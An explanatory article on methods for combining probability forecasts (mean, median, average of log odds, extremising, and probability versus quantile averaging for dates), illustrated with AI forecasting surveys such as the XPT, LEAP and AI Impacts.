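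The drawback is that well-informed outliers have no influence either. If the two most optimistic people in the example learned something and raised their forecasts from 40% and 80% to 95% and 99%, the median would stay at 20%. *metaculus and medians*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that a group that wants this knowledge has to let outliers move the forecast, but penalize them heavily for doing so without good information, as a prediction market does.

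### When new evidence arrives

The main theoretical argument for averaging log odds is that a group gets the same result whether its members update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts, provided they agree on the evidence's likelihood ratio. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the event will happen divided by how probable it is if the event won't. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies each person's odds by this ratio, so everyone's log odds change by the same amount, and so does the average.

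Suppose the system's developer publishes a strong result on a similar test, and all five people agree that such a result is four times as likely if the system is going to pass than if it is going to fail. Their forecasts become 17%, 31%, 50%, 73% and 94%. The average of log odds is now 57%, and updating the old average of 25% on the same news also gives 57%. The mean of the new forecasts is 53%, but updating the old mean of 31% gives 64%. The median goes from 20% to 50% either way, because the news doesn't change the order of the five forecasts.

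This consistency is less valuable than it looks. The five people disagreed about how likely the developer was to publish such a result. Those who expected the system to pass thought it more likely, and the developer did publish one, so perhaps the group should now trust them more. If it weights each person's new forecast by the probability that person had given to the result being published, the mean is 64%, the same as updating the old mean gave. The mean is therefore consistent if the weights change with the evidence in this way, while the average of log odds is consistent only if everyone's weight stays the same.

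The mean is the right rule when exactly one of the forecasts is correct and nobody knows which. For example, one model of AI progress might assume that present methods are enough to reach some milestone, and another that they are not. If the models give 10% and 0.1%, and each assumption is equally likely to hold, the chance of reaching the milestone is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 5%. Averaging log odds would give 1%, which is wrong here. The case for the mean is weaker with most human forecasters, because they have usually weighed several assumptions already.

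Both averages have another fault when forecasters hold different information. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that averaged probabilities end up too close to 50%. Extremising is meant to correct this.

### Tests on resolved questions

An analyst scored the three rules on 856 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The last column below comes from a slightly earlier run on 847 questions without those weights.

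| Rule | Brier score | Log score | Brier score without recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of log odds | 0.116 | −0.37 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | −0.38 | 0.134 |
| Mean | 0.122 | −0.39 | 0.138 |

The average of log odds came first on both the log score and the Brier score, although only the mean has a guarantee for the Brier score. The differences were small. On the log score, the best rule gave about 2% more probability to what happened than the worst, for example 51% instead of 50%. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved each rule's Brier score by 0.013 to 0.016, which is more than the difference of 0.006 to 0.008 between the best and worst rules.

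These results came without standard errors, but a rough estimate is possible. On a single question, the difference between two rules' Brier scores is twice the gap between their forecasts times the distance from the midpoint of those forecasts to the outcome. That distance is typically about 0.35, the square root of the average Brier score. If the two rules typically differ by 5 percentage points, their scores differ by about 0.035 on a typical question, and the standard error over 856 independent questions is about 0.0012. The lead of 0.005 or 0.006 for the average of log odds is then four or five standard errors, and would still be more than two if the rules typically differed by 10 points. The average of log odds therefore probably did better on these questions, but the difference of 0.001 between the median and the mean could easily be chance.

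It is less clear that the average of log odds would keep its lead elsewhere. Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, and until about 2020 their combined forecasts were too close to 50%. When all the forecasts are on the same side of 50%, averaging log odds always gives a result at least as far from 50% as the mean. On questions about unlikely events, it therefore gives a lower forecast than the mean, which happens to correct both errors. Once the analysts extremised each rule's forecasts by the factor that suited that rule best, the mean and the average of log odds had the same Brier score, although the average of log odds still had the better log score.

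The data also included only forecasts from 1% to 99%. The rules differ most on very small probabilities, which this range excludes, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would perform on forecasts of extinction.

Results from other question sets mostly agree. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters, and found that the average of log odds did better than the mean and the median, even without extremising. In 1978, David Seaver tested 11 groups of four people on 100 trivia questions and found little difference between the mean and the average of log odds. The probabilities in his experiment were between 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually give similar results.

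*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests how well AI models forecast, combined the forecasts of its three best models. The median had a Brier score of 0.197 and the log-odds rule 0.194, and two standard errors were about 0.024 for each score. The difference between the scores is probably less uncertain than either score alone, because much of the uncertainty comes from which questions were in the set, and this affects both rules alike. Even so, a gap of 0.003 is weak evidence for either rule.

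None of these tests covers AI questions separately. The gain from combining forecasts in the XPT doesn't show which method is most accurate for them either, because the Forecasting Research Institute compared the median only with individual participants and simple trend rules. If most answers lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the average of log odds typically differ by no more than 3 percentage points, so the choice between them hardly matters. The choice does matter for rare events, but nobody has the outcomes needed to test which is more accurate.

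### What AI surveys use

The XPT's organisers report medians. Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. There are good practical reasons to use the median here. Averaging log odds would give a probability of zero unless the organisers first removed or replaced the answers of zero, and the result would then depend on how they did it. The median requires no such decision. A mean would depend mainly on the few people who gave the highest risks.

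The median of 0.38% is the estimate of the superforecaster in the middle, not the group's average estimate of the risk. A policymaker who believes the more worried forecasters may have the right model of AI has reason to look at the mean as well or, better, at the full range of answers.

LEAP also reports medians for most questions, except where probabilities have to add up to 100%. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asks which will best match the world in 2030. Murphy and colleagues report averages here because each panellist's answers sum to 100%, so the averages do too. On average, experts gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

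The medians can fail to add up to 100% even with three people. For example, the first person might give the three scenarios 60%, 30% and 10%, the second 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for every scenario is then 30%, so the total is only 90%. Averaging the log odds of each scenario separately gives about 29% each, for a total of 88%.

Rescaling makes the results sum to 100%, but it can change a probability on which the panellists agree. If one panellist gives three scenarios probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%, the mean for the first scenario is 50%. The usual extension of the log-odds rule to several outcomes, which takes the geometric mean for each scenario and then rescales, gives it 56%.

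Surveys that ask for dates have to combine whole probability distributions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of AI experts, used a median method because recent research had found advantages over the more common practice of averaging quantiles. The original plan for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, was to average everyone's probabilities for each year, as an earlier survey had done. The final analysis instead fitted a two-parameter curve to each person's answers and took the median of each parameter. This hardly changed the year by which the group gave a 50% chance, but it made the combined curve steeper, so the group looked more certain about the timing.

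## When does extremising help, and when does it hurt?

Combined forecasts come out too close to 50% when the forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start at 50% on whether an AI system will pass a test. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the system will pass as if it will fail. Each person's odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, so all three forecast 67%. Combining their forecasts by mean, median or average log odds also gives 67%. Someone who had seen all three pieces of evidence would double the odds three times, to 8:1, and forecast 89%.

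If all three people had read the same piece of evidence, 67% would be right. Their answers are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the answers can't tell the cases apart. To extremise sensibly, organisers need to estimate how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

| Evidence, each piece worth 2:1 | Each person says | All the evidence together gives | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
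| Three separate pieces | 67% | 89% | 3 |
| One piece that everyone saw, plus one separate piece each | 80% | 94% | 2 |
| One piece that everyone saw | 67% | 67% | 1 |

The factor is the number by which extremising multiplies the combined log odds. If L is the average of the log odds and d is the factor,

extremised log odds = d × L

Extremising a combined probability p by a factor d gives p^d/(p^d + (1 − p)^d). A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a factor below 1 pulls it towards 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows how the best amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when the average should be made less extreme instead.

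Baron and colleagues describe how forecasters can produce this effect without making a mistake. A forecaster who has seen one or two strong pieces of evidence knows that the rest might point the other way, so she makes a less extreme forecast. Her own forecasts may be well calibrated. But the group as a whole has more of the evidence, so its forecast should be more confident than hers. If everyone's caution multiplies the log odds by some number c below 1, multiplying by 1/c undoes it.

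Random error also tends to pull the mean towards 50%. Suppose the evidence supports odds of 9:1, or 90%, and two people misjudge the odds by a factor of nine in opposite directions. One says 98.8% and the other 50%. Their mean is 74%, because a forecast can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Averaging their log odds gives 90%. The mean therefore usually needs more extremising than the other two rules.

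Forecasts from language models may need extremising for a different reason. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models give forecasts too close to 50%, for example 60% when about 85% would be right, probably because of how developers train them on human feedback. Each forecast is too cautious on its own, so extremising can help even if all the forecasts use the same information.

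### Starting points other than 50%

Multiplying log odds moves a forecast away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters started at 50%. Suppose the three forecasters had started at 10%, because only one system in ten passes such tests. Each then finds separate evidence worth 2:1 and says 18%. Together, their evidence gives odds of 8:9, or 47%. But tripling the log odds of 18% gives 1%, so extremising has moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

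The base-rate version avoids this. If L₀ is the log odds of the base rate,

extremised log odds = L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

With a base rate of 10% and a factor of 3, this gives the correct 47%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that any weighted average of differing forecasts needs a similar correction that moves it away from the average expected before anyone has seen evidence.

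For rare events, the result of extremising depends heavily on the starting point. The superforecasters' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Extremising it away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 gives 0.0065%, while extremising it away from a base rate of 0.01% by the same factor gives about 5%. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate the right base rate, so the extremised forecast mostly reflects the analyst's choice of starting point.

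### A factor from theory

The factor of 1.73 comes from a theorem. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that would work reasonably well without knowing how the forecasters' information overlaps. For k forecasters, it is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1)

This gives 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten. As the group grows, the factor approaches √3, about 1.73. It stays well below k, the right factor for fully separate evidence, because it must also work for groups whose members share most of what they know.

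The theorem assumes that the person combining the forecasts knows the base rate, that accuracy is measured by squared error, as in the Brier score, and that each additional person's information adds less the more the group already knows. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example that violates the last condition. Two people each see a random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the event happens only if the bits differ. Each person alone can only forecast 50%, but together they know the answer. No extremising factor can recover that answer from two forecasts of 50%.

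Extremising does help in one of their examples, where two people estimate how often a coin lands heads. At first, every frequency from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and each person then sees a different toss. Anyone who sees heads should estimate 67%, but if both see heads, the right estimate from the two tosses together is 75%. Multiplying the average's distance from the 50% base rate by the theorem's factor of 1.29 raises it from 67% to 72%, which is closer but still too low.

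The factor maximises the group's worst-case improvement over the base rate. With five forecasters, averaging captures at least 34% of the improvement that someone with everybody's information could achieve. Extremising by 1.53 raises this minimum to 41%. But if all five people have the same information, the plain average is already right and extremising can only add error.

The theorem also concerns averages of quantities, such as forecasts of economic growth. Analysts who apply its factor to log odds go beyond what Neyman and Roughgarden proved. Neyman advises choosing the factor from data, with the theory as a guide.

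### Tests on resolved questions

Baron and colleagues looked for the best extremising factors using 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, each with two possible answers. For each question, they split the forecasters into a more expert half and a less expert half, based on how they rated their own knowledge.

| Group and rule | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
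|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremising reduced the Brier score by 9% to 29%. The factors also fit the explanation, because the mean needed a higher extremising factor than the median, and less expert forecasters, who presumably knew they were missing more information, needed a higher one than experts.

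However, the researchers chose each factor to give the best score on the same questions they then used to measure the gain. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremising does the most damage on such questions. The factors are also uncertain. Baron and colleagues report an error of 0.09 for the factor of 3.08, but this is how much the factor varied when they left out one question at a time. The ordinary standard error is about nine times larger, roughly 0.8.

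In their 2014 study of 69 geopolitical questions, Satopää and colleagues extremised the average of log odds and found that this beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts. Their formula has only one adjustable number, which limits overfitting, but a value fitted to one set of questions can still be wrong for another.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested the theorem's factor on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. All the results below come from aggregates that give more weight to recent forecasts.

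| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | −0.392 |
| Mean, extremised by 1.60 | 0.112 | −0.355 |
| Average of log odds | 0.116 | −0.370 |
| Average of log odds, extremised by 1.55 | 0.111 | −0.350 |
| Average of log odds, theorem's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | −0.351 |
| Average of log odds, theorem's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | −0.340 |

Sevilla chose the factors of 1.55 and 1.60 because they gave close to the best log score on these questions. The theorem's factor did about as well without being fitted to them, which is the strongest evidence here that the gain doesn't come entirely from hindsight. Extremising away from 50% gave only about 2% more probability to what happened than the plain average of log odds did.

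The best result used a base rate of 36%, the share of these same questions that resolved yes. Sevilla acknowledges that nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, although he found it fairly stable over time. The size of the gain is also puzzling. Moving forecasts away from 36% instead of 50% raises all of them, adding about 0.4 to the log odds on every question. Metaculus users already tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, so higher forecasts would probably make this error worse. Somebody should repeat the test on new questions before organisers rely on it.

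### The objection from hindsight

The analyst who ran the earlier comparison on 847 Metaculus questions thought Sevilla's case for extremising relied too much on past results. Unless a set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated, some extremising factor will improve it in hindsight. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards. A factor fitted mainly to the older questions would therefore correct for underconfidence that had largely disappeared.

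The analyst therefore chose the factor using the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremised forecasts scored slightly better, but the analyst found them hard to distinguish from the median or the plain average of log odds. Metaculus users can also see the community forecast before they enter their own, which spreads information between them and reduces the need to extremise.

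The choice of factor also matters. On the 847 questions, extremising the average of log odds by a factor of 2.5 improved its Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its log score from −0.370 to −0.386, because it made a few wrong forecasts very confident.

On a small set of questions, extremising can easily look useful even when it is harmful. Suppose a group forecasts 90% on each of 20 independent questions and is perfectly calibrated. Raising every forecast to 95% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025 per question. But it improves the score whenever an event happens, and one event that doesn't happen cancels the gains from about 12 that do. The extremised forecasts therefore get the better average score if at most one of the 20 events fails to happen, which has a 39% chance.

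### Extremising forecasts of AI

The XPT's experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold level at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025, and its superforecasters gave 2.3%. Multiplying their log odds by 1.73 would have reduced these forecasts to about 1.6% and 0.15%. An AI system did reach gold level by then, so extremising would have lowered the experts' log score by 1.7 and the superforecasters' by 2.7. The Brier score would have changed less because it cannot exceed 1. The superforecasters' would have risen from 0.95 to nearly 1.

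This example shows how extremising can fail when a group shares a bias, but a handful of related results isn't enough to test the rule. Extremising is based on the assumption that people who agree have found separate evidence for the same conclusion. If they agree because they all underestimate how fast language models are improving, extremising adds to the error.

Extremising away from a base rate can raise or lower a forecast, depending on the base rate chosen. The theorem's factor lowers the experts' 8.6% to about 4% if the base rate is 20%, but raises it to about 33% if the base rate is 1%. A milestone that no AI system has reached before has no obvious base rate, so reasonable analysts could choose either figure.

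AI Digest asked three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, and all three ratings rose. The forecasts for a rise were 60%, 65% and 30%. Extremising them away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 improves the first two but lowers the third to 19%, so the average Brier score worsens slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28.

Extremising should help AI forecasts most when forecasters hold separate information, for example if they work at different companies and know different unpublished results. Suppose five people start at a base rate of 10%, and one of them learns something that justifies 90%. The average of their log odds corresponds to only 21%. Extremising away from 10% by the theorem's factor raises this to 30%, while a factor of 5 would recover the 90%. But a factor of 5 would also greatly exaggerate the effect of any news that all five had read.

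Most panels don't record who knew what, so organisers have to judge how much the forecasters' information overlaps from how they collected the forecasts. Forecasts that people make alone probably contain more separate information than those they make after months of discussion, as in the later stages of the XPT. A questionnaire that gives everyone the same background figures also increases the overlap. If prizes lead people to exaggerate, extremising would make forecasts that are already too confident even more extreme.

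### Correcting a shared lean

If a group has consistently underestimated AI progress, the natural correction is to shift all its forecasts towards faster progress:

corrected log odds = L + s

The number s is the same for every question, so the correction multiplies all the odds by the same amount, which extremising can't do. *Extremizing with the logistic model* derives extremising from the assumption that forecasters' log odds are all too small by the same proportion, and notes that the result doesn't follow if their error is a fixed amount added in one direction.

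Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, used a correction with one parameter that makes forecasts more or less extreme and another that raises or lowers all of them. Correcting each person's forecasts and then averaging the log odds gave a 26.7% better Brier score than simple averaging, and a better forecast on 86% of the problems. These figures measure the whole procedure, so they don't show how much of the gain came from raising or lowering the forecasts.

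For the olympiad, tripling the odds would have helped:

| Treatment | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Log odds multiplied by 1.73 | 1.6% | 0.15% |
| Odds tripled | 22% | 6.6% |
| Odds divided by three | 3.0% | 0.8% |

Tripling the odds would have raised the experts' log score by 0.94 and the superforecasters' by 1.05. If no AI system had reached gold level, tripling would have lowered their scores by 0.16 and 0.05 respectively. For the experts, tripling therefore raises the score on average if the right probability was above about 14%. It would also have improved the Brier score for OpenAI's three risk ratings from 0.26 to 0.08. But the factor of three is arbitrary. All of these events happened, so multiplying the odds by a hundred would have scored even better, and the best factor can't be determined from these data.

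We can test the size of the correction on benchmark scores by taking it from one contest and applying it to another. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, the forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low by 38 and 11 points, an average of about 24. The table shows the results of applying this correction, and a smaller one of 10 points, to the four benchmarks in AI Digest's survey that were scored as percentages.

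| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Plus 10 points | Plus 24 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 98% | 100% (the maximum) | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 72% | 86% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70% | 84% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 50% | 64% | 40.7% |
| Average error, in points | 10.1 | 9.8 | 14.5 | |

Adding 24 points, the correction from the earlier contest, would have made the forecasts worse, even though most of the errors were in the expected direction. Adding 10 points would have made almost no difference. Without SWE-bench Verified, which has faulty tests, adding 10 points cuts the average error from 11.1 to 7.3 points, but adding 24 still raises it to 12.9. Four benchmarks are too few to establish the right correction. The two groups also differed, since AI Digest's readers expected unusually fast progress, and a bias measured in one group may be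 much smaller or absent in another.

Organisers also have to decide which questions to correct, and in which direction. A correction for faster progress should raise the probability that a score will exceed 80%, but lower the probability that it will stay below 50%. The forecasts in Prieto's data were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power and paper counts, so shifting them all upwards would have improved some and worsened others.

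The direction of the errors can also change over time. An organiser who relied on Metaculus's record in July 2021 might have shifted AI forecasts down, less than a year before the large underestimates on MATH and MMLU. On the olympiad question, a downward shift that divided the odds by three would have cut the experts' forecast from 8.6% to 3.0%.

A correction can also become wrong because forecasters learn from the mistakes it was meant to fix. If they have already raised their forecasts after a series of surprises, a further shift counts those surprises twice. Suppose a group now forecasts 40% and the correct probability is also 40%. Tripling the odds raises the forecast to 67% and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.07, more than ten times the improvement from the theorem's factor on Metaculus.

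## How should forecasts of dates be combined?

The rules so far turn several probabilities for one event into a single probability. A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone gives a probability for each year that the milestone will have been reached by then. On a graph, one person's forecast is a curve that rises from near 0% over time. Organisers can average these curves in two directions, and the results can be decades apart.

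Probability averaging works year by year. For each year, organisers average everyone's probability that the event will have happened by then. Quantile averaging works level by level. A quantile is the year by which a person gives the event a stated probability, so the 50% quantile is that person's median. For each level, organisers average everyone's years. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the event happens by year t, and Qᵢ(p) is the year in which that probability reaches p, the rules are:

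- Probability average by year t: [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]/n
- Quantile average at level p: [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)]/n

Suppose expert A is sure that AI will reach a milestone between 2028 and 2032, and expert B is sure it will do so between 2050 and 2070. Each thinks all dates in their period equally likely. A's probability that the milestone has been reached rises to p in the year 2028 + 4p, and B's does so in 2050 + 20p. The quantile average is the mean of these two dates, so it reaches probability p in 2039 + 12p.

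| Chance by | Expert A | Expert B | Probability average | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 2035 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2045 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2051 | 100% | 5% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 2060 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Averaging probabilities gives a 50% chance of the milestone by 2035, while averaging quantiles gives 0%. The quantile average has a median of 2045, a year that neither expert thinks possible, and it reaches 100% by 2051, when B gives the milestone only a 5% chance. The probability average has no single median because it stays at 50% from 2032 to 2050.

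The better answer depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree about whether present methods are enough, one of them is probably about right, and 2045 is a bad guess either way. If they had both estimated the speed of the same trend from noisy data, a date in between would be reasonable, but both would have been far too confident.

### What happens to the disagreement

Both averages have the same mean date, 2045 in the example, but the standard deviation is 15.6 years for the probability average and 3.5 years for the quantile average.

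In a quantile average, the gap between the 25% year and the 75% year is the average of the experts' individual gaps. A's gap is two years and B's is ten, so the combined gap is six years. It would still be six if all of B's dates were a century later. The distance between the experts' dates therefore has no effect on how uncertain the combined forecast looks.

Probability averaging turns disagreement into uncertainty:

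variance of the probability average = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual mean dates

In the example, the two terms are 17 and 225, so disagreement accounts for 93% of the total. This can be too much, because a calibrated forecaster's range already allows for her own errors. Those errors are part of the reason she disagrees with other people, so adding the disagreement counts them twice.

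*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* illustrates quantile averaging and probability averaging with two bell curves. The quantile average is a single bell curve between the two, while the probability average has two humps if the curves are far enough apart. Suppose five forecasters give bell curves of equal width, and their central dates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 years. In the second row below, all five also share an error with a standard deviation of 15 years, and each is overconfident.

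| Situation | Width each person states | Actual error of the average date | Width of quantile average | Width of probability average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, calibrated forecasters | 10 years | 4.5 years | 10 years | 13.4 years |
| Shared error added, overconfident forecasters | 5 years | 15.7 years | 5 years | 10.2 years |

In the first case, both averages are too wide, and the quantile average is closer. In the second, both are too narrow, and the probability average is closer. Neither average can account for the shared error, because that error moves all five dates together and causes no disagreement.

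### Tests of the two averages

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the two methods on forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular survey of economists. Quantile averaging was more accurate when the probability average was too wide. It was also more accurate when the probability average was too narrow, which is surprising because the quantile average is always narrower still. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, attributes this partly to the shape of the quantile average, which puts more probability a moderate distance from the centre and less in the far tails. The review also cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging did better than probability averaging when the individual forecasts had large biases.

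Evidence from other expert panels, however, favors averaging probabilities over averaging quantiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examines 49 studies of expert judgment and tests whether true values fell in each range of the combined forecasts about as often as the forecasts implied. Quantile averages failed this test at the 5% level in 28 studies, while equally weighted averages of probabilities failed in only two. A perfectly calibrated method would fail in about two or three by chance.

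Overconfidence is the most likely reason for the conflict. If experts give ranges that are too narrow, quantile averaging keeps them too narrow, while probability averaging widens them. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the choice as specific to each application and proposes a family of averages between the two. But choosing among them based on evidence requires forecasts whose outcomes are known, which nobody has for the arrival of human-level AI.

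Averaging probabilities seems the safer choice for AI dates. Experts disagree about whether current methods can succeed at all, which is closer to the example of A and B than to a disagreement about next year's inflation. The forecasters in Steinhardt's benchmark contest were also badly overconfident, although they were predicting test scores, not dates. The economic results are a reason for doubt, but economists forecasting growth can learn from frequent outcomes, and their central estimates rarely differ as much as forecasts of AGI do.

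If an odd number of people give curves that rise steadily, taking medians gives the same result in both directions. For example, if more than half of them give at least 30% by 2040, the median probability by 2040 is at least 30%. Those same people have a 30% year of 2040 or earlier, so the median 30% year is also 2040 or earlier. With an even number of people, the two directions can give different results, as they do for A and B. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that medians are better calibrated than averaged probabilities if the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, but we can't safely assume either condition for forecasts of AI.

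### How AI Impacts gets its dates

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. The best-known question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) combined the 2023 answers by averaging probabilities. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's pairs and then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. The average reached 50% in 2047, which does not mean that half the researchers expected the milestone by then.

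The same method gave 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, gave 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect later events. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits.

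A two-parameter curve generally can't match all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found cases where the fitted curve was far from one of them. For example, one researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that match all three answers hardly changed the combined result, though, so the choice of averaging rule matters much more.

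The rule's effect is visible in the answers before anyone fits a curve to them. The table shows what researchers said in 2023 when AI Impacts asked for the probability within a given number of years. Some researchers instead answered a second question, about when machines would be able to do every occupation.

| Chance within | All tasks, mean | All tasks, median | All occupations, mean | All occupations, median |
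|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 20 years | 35% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 55% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The mean is higher throughout because a minority of experts gave high probabilities to early dates. A government planning for the next ten years would get nearly double the estimated chance of high-level machine intelligence by using the mean.

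Adamczewski also reanalysed the survey using medians. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight, on the grounds that they describe nearly the same event.

| Question and rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, averaged probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, averaged probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

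The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from including the occupations question. When Adamczewski applied the median to each question separately, the years with a 50% chance stayed close to the originals. The median mostly affects the earlier and later parts of the curve, making the group look more certain. The gap between the years with a 20% and an 80% chance is 55 years with the median, compared with 79 for tasks and nearly 800 for occupations when probabilities are averaged.

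This apparent certainty can be misleading. When asked about occupations, one large cluster of researchers gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100, and another gave probabilities near 100%. The median rises steeply when the middle answer moves from the first cluster to the second, even if no individual is confident about that period. On the combined question, the middle half of the probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski is confident that analysts should publish this range, but has very little confidence that using the median is better than averaging probabilities.

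Averaging log odds isn't practical here, because for almost any year some curves are effectively at 0% or 100%. When Adamczewski tried replacing the extreme values, he had to treat everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90% to get a result close to the plain average of probabilities.

### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts asks researchers for dates in two ways. Half estimate the chance of high-level machine intelligence within fixed numbers of years, such as 20. The other half estimate how many years it will take for that chance to reach fixed levels, such as 50%.

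Experts consistently give later forecasts when asked how likely an event is by fixed years than when asked in which year it reaches fixed probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers given fixed years reached a 50% chance in 2057, 34 years after the survey, while those given fixed probabilities reached it in 2040, after 17 years. The published date of 2047 combines both groups, so AI Impacts could have made it ten years later by giving everyone fixed years, or seven years earlier by giving everyone fixed probabilities.

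AI Impacts used both wordings in both years, so the wording cannot explain the 13-year fall in the published date between 2022 and 2023, even though the 17-year gap is larger than that fall. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was 34 years, shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. In 2023, the averaged curve for all occupations reached 50% in 2116, which was 69 years later than the curve for all tasks. In the latest survey, Portfolio reports 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years. The question told researchers to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the later date for occupations should not include time for economic deployment, though Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they note two differences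 between the questions. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupations question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

Adding respondents would not remove these effects, because everyone who answers the same version shares them. Asking both ways shows how large the effects are, but it can't show which version is more accurate without outcomes to check against.

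### LEAP's date for AGI

LEAP mainly reports medians, which for dates means the median year at each probability level. Its organisers also estimate pooled distributions, which keep the disagreement between panellists. That disagreement makes up 51% of the total variation across LEAP's questions, so averaging panellists' quantiles instead would leave at most 49% of the pooled variance, or 70% of the pooled standard deviation.

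In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel two questions about AGI. Panellists first gave the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The widely quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100.

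If one person held all these beliefs, multiplying by 80% would give that person's overall probabilities.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is about 2057, roughly seven years later than the published median. The year is an estimate because it depends on how the probability rises between 2050 and 2065.

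Strictly, nobody can multiply these medians, because different people may be in the middle on each question. Suppose three panellists give the following answers.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Third | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

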